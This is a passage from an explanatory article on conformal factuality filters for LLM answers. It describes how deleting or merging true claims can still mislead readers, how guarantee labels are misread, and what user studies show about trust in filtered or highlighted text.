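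The splitter may leave out a remark about ambiguity because it isn't a fact about any of the people, and the merger usually can't put it back. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, the prompt for merging biographies restricted the model to the facts provided, and the prompt for Google questions also ruled out added commentary. These instructions help prevent fabrication, but they also stop the merger from mentioning that something is missing.

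Losing an exception can be more dangerous. Suppose someone asks about an invented migraine drug, Tarvolex, and the system's threshold is 0.75:

| Claim | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tarvolex relieves migraine. | 0.94 | Keep |
| Adults can take one tablet up to twice a day. | 0.86 | Keep |
| People with kidney disease should not take Tarvolex. | 0.62 | Delete (true) |

The remaining text is true, so it counts as a success under the error-free guarantee, but a reader with kidney disease could reasonably conclude from it that the drug is safe for them. Frequency scoring counts how many extra responses contain a claim, so the warning can score low because the model often leaves it out of short answers, even if the model never contradicts it.

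Removing a qualification can also mislead. Kekatos and colleagues mention a genuine quotation with its qualifying sentence removed, a common technique in influence operations. Each remaining word is authentic, so checking the quotation alone won't find anything wrong.

Making a claim vaguer can also mislead. Chan and colleagues give the premise "Tariffs for France will go up 10%". It follows logically that tariffs will go up for "either France or some other European countries", but readers of this vaguer claim will think other countries may be affected. The earlier example of coarsening, "Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020", is true but suggests that the date is in dispute, when the uncertainty is only the model's.

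### True claims that add up to a false story

True claims about different people can combine into a biography of someone who never existed. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes Llama 2 13B's biography of Dick Hanley, which says that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The Dick Hanley born in 1936 was a swimmer, and the one who died in 1970 was a different man, from American football. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography's *FActScore* is 100%.

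To find out how common this is, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. Their own metric, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then matches each group to one person's Wikipedia page and checks the claims against that page only. Annotators applied both metrics to 100 biographies from each of three models:

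| Model | *FActScore* | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's texts nearly always seemed to be about one person but combined information about 1.7 people on average. Llama scored higher than Tulu when each claim was checked separately, but lower when the claims had to be true of the same person. In an automatic version of the test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only slightly higher than the smaller one, with a D-FActScore of 86.4% compared with 86.0%.

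ChatGPT usually distinguished between the people, and newer models probably do so more reliably. But a claim filter can undo this if the splitter drops the details that identify each person, as in the earlier example of Ann Jansson.

An answer can also mislead by putting true claims in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. Putting the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence, which shifts the blame onto Amy.

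Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini divided each summary into events, and the researchers reordered them. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, as if the events had happened in the new order. In the easiest of the four difficulty levels, 80–90% of event pairs are in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5–15% are. People who checked 200 of the texts found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

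Zheng and colleagues then tested whether automatic judges could tell the true summaries from the reordered ones. These are the average AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Judge | What it checks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* with GPT-4o mini | Claims | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 32B | The whole text | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 0.64 |

Checking claims one at a time was no better than guessing. Reading the whole text helped, but even the best judge reached an AUC of only 0.69 on the easiest level and 0.59 on the hardest. Current models are much stronger than the ones tested, so whole-text judges might do better in a new test. Stronger models are less likely to help a method that discards the order of events before it checks anything. Zheng and colleagues' method, which checks the order as well as the facts, did more than 8% better than the existing claim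 and sentence methods.

A splitter could similarly list the order of events as a separate claim, such as "Amy went out with John before Mike was violent". This turns a misleading implication into a false claim, which a filter can score and delete. The same approach works for causes, but a splitter can't list every inference a reader might draw.

### How readers can misread the guarantee

Suppose an interface labels every filtered answer "90% guaranteed". The actual guarantee is that at least 90% of responses contain no false claims, but a reader could easily misread the label.

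Reading a 90% guarantee for whole answers as "each statement is 90% likely to be true" makes people too cautious about answers with many claims. The reverse mistake, applying a guarantee about claims to whole answers, is more harmful. If 90% of claims are true, the share of ten-claim answers without errors could be as low as 35%, even if errors are independent.

The label "This answer is 90% likely to be free of errors" states a marginal guarantee, meaning one that holds on average across answers. The chance may be much lower for an obscure subject such as Edda Marwick, although her biography carries the same label as everyone else's.

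A guarantee that 90% of answers are free of errors counts empty answers as error-free, so the percentage can be lower among answers with any content.

**"The answer includes everything I need to know."** The guarantee covers only what remains in the text, as the Tarvolex example shows.

A label could avoid some of these problems by describing a test result: "In our tests, 83 out of 100 answers like this one contained no errors." The developer would have to measure that figure on non-empty answers and explain what "like this one" means, and the figure would still be an average. How readers and practitioners interpret such assurances is an open problem according to Kekatos and colleagues, who argue that "a guarantee no non-expert can interpret has no democratic value".

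### What readers do with deleted or marked text

Researchers know more about how people react to the text itself. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 employees of their company ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the claims were false. Each participant saw four biographies in one of five formats, with a link to the subject's Wikipedia page. After reading each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct.

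| Format | Trust in the system (1–5) | Statements judged correctly | Perceived completeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 3.45 |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 3.39 |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 3.61 |
| False parts deleted | 3.87 | 86% | 3.07 |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 3.43 |

People trusted the system significantly more when it deleted the false parts or made them vague. They were also better at judging statements than people who saw the false parts highlighted, though not significantly better than those who saw the original text. Perceived completeness didn't differ significantly either, even though the deleted version had lost much of its content and marked each gap with "[..]". Do and Geyer suggest that participants didn't miss the deleted information because they didn't know the subjects. Many users of a factuality filter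 would be in the same position, since people often ask about things they don't know.

The results probably make deletion look better than it would be in practice. Do and Geyer used human labels, so they removed only false claims. A statement's absence from the shortened biography was therefore a reliable sign that it was false. A real filter also deletes true claims, so a reader who treats missing statements as false would often be wrong.

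Highlighting did better in another study from the same company, IBM. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 104 employees each, in which parts of an answer were coloured according to how well a source supported them. When every phrase was coloured, average trust rose from 2.63 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. Participants preferred coloured phrases to coloured words. In the second experiment, which had more words to mark, colouring single words made the answer harder to check than leaving it plain.

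The two studies measured different things, which may explain why their findings on highlighting conflict. In the second study, every participant saw the plain version first and then rated the coloured ones, so they could see what the colours added. Do and colleagues also didn't test whether people judged the facts any better. The few participants who had thought the plain answer was accurate trusted it less after seeing the colours, which suggests that the colours can correct misplaced trust as well as increase it.

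Higher trust isn't a benefit if it applies equally to wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. There were 25 participants in each of five groups. These are the results for four of the groups:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
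|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues found that an argument in favour of an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only showing arguments both for and against raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The evidence that it lowered acceptance of wrong answers is weak, because each group judged only about 100 of them, and people who saw both arguments accepted about six fewer than people who saw the answer alone. A "90% guaranteed" label resembles a one-sided argument, so it might have a similar effect, although the researchers didn't test labels.

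Most readers won't make up for these problems by checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users rarely verify answers systematically, and that they find fluent, well-structured text more trustworthy whether or not it is accurate. A good merger produces this kind of text. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of answers based on retrieved documents, also found that trust didn't always match the quality of the answer. Some participants ignored the explanations when they felt they already knew the topic.

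### Disclosing what the filter removed

The simplest remedy is to tell readers about the deletions. When Do and Geyer interviewed six people about possible designs, most preferred a short "[..]" to a longer notice or no mark. Adding a notice doesn't change the guarantee on the retained claims. The program can count the deletions exactly, but it should add the notice itself instead of asking the merger to do it.

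Readers can't tell from a count of removed statements what they are missing. For Tarvolex, "The system removed one statement" is much less useful than "The system removed a statement about who should not take this drug". The second notice includes the subject of the deleted claim, so it is partly a claim itself, and a judge would have to check it during calibration.

A medical system could instead show every warning, whatever its score, and label the low-scoring ones as unconfirmed. An unnecessary warning usually does less harm than a missing one. The guarantee would then cover only the rest of the text.

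### Marking doubtful text in place

A system could also leave the response intact and mark the claims it would otherwise have deleted. With the same scores and threshold, the guarantee becomes

P(some unmarked claim is false) ≤ α.

Bedi and colleagues make this kind of guarantee about flagged sentences in medical summaries. It needs no merging step and leaves exceptions and alternatives in place. The list of four people called John Estes would remain, with the doubtful entries flagged.

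The drawback is that readers still see the false claims, and the guarantee doesn't cover how many of the marked claims are false. In Marwick's biography, the system would mark three claims, one of them true. Marks can also give readers too much confidence in the rest of the text. *HoT* (2025), which highlights the facts that an answer relies on, raises the concern that highlights may lead users to accept wrong answers. As a possible remedy, the researchers had a second model rate its confidence in each highlight, so that an interface could show the rating as a lighter or darker colour. The second model gave a low rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in correct ones, a small difference.

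Do and Geyer suggest hiding doubtful text until the reader moves the mouse over it, as a compromise. The guarantee would then cover only the text readers see at first.

### Calibrating on the whole answer

Neither disclosure nor marking extends the guarantee to misleading text. To do that, the judge has to read the merged answer together with the question, and reject it if it is false or would mislead. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem also covers a judge of this kind, and the result is

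P(the judge rejects the merged answer) ≤ α.

This would cover a missing warning, a mixture of two people and errors that the merger introduces, as far as the judge can recognise them. But it can make the filter much stricter. For Tarvolex, the judge might decide as follows:

| Delete claims scoring at or below | Remaining text | Every claim true? | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Benefit, dose and warning | Yes | Accept |
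| 0.62 | Benefit and dose | Yes | Reject |
| 0.86 | Benefit | Yes | Accept |
| 0.94 | None | Yes | Accept |

When the judge checks claims separately, this response has a safe threshold of −∞, because no claim is false. When the judge checks the whole answer, the safe threshold is 0.86, because every version filtered at a stricter threshold must also pass. Although the full answer was fine, the response now pushes up the threshold used for all answers. If many calibration responses are like this, the filter will return more empty answers.

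A better filter can avoid part of this loss by treating the dose as dependent on the warning, as Rubin-Toles and colleagues do with the steps of a calculation. Deleting the warning then also deletes the dose, so the misleading version never appears and the safe threshold returns to −∞.

Finding a good judge is harder, because whole-text judges can be as unreliable as the MontageLie results show, and people may disagree about what a typical reader would infer. Chan and colleagues propose asking a language model to list the inferences readers are likely to draw, then checking each against the evidence. For the shortened Tarvolex answer, the list might include "People with kidney disease can take Tarvolex", which the evidence contradicts. Chan and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and they acknowledge that the model could invent irrelevant inferences or reproduce social biases.

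The judge should also see the answer exactly as users will, including any marks and notices, which change what people infer. The two sentences about Sleepy John Estes might mislead by themselves but be acceptable below a notice that several people share the name. If the system shows such notices after deployment, it has to show the same kind during calibration.
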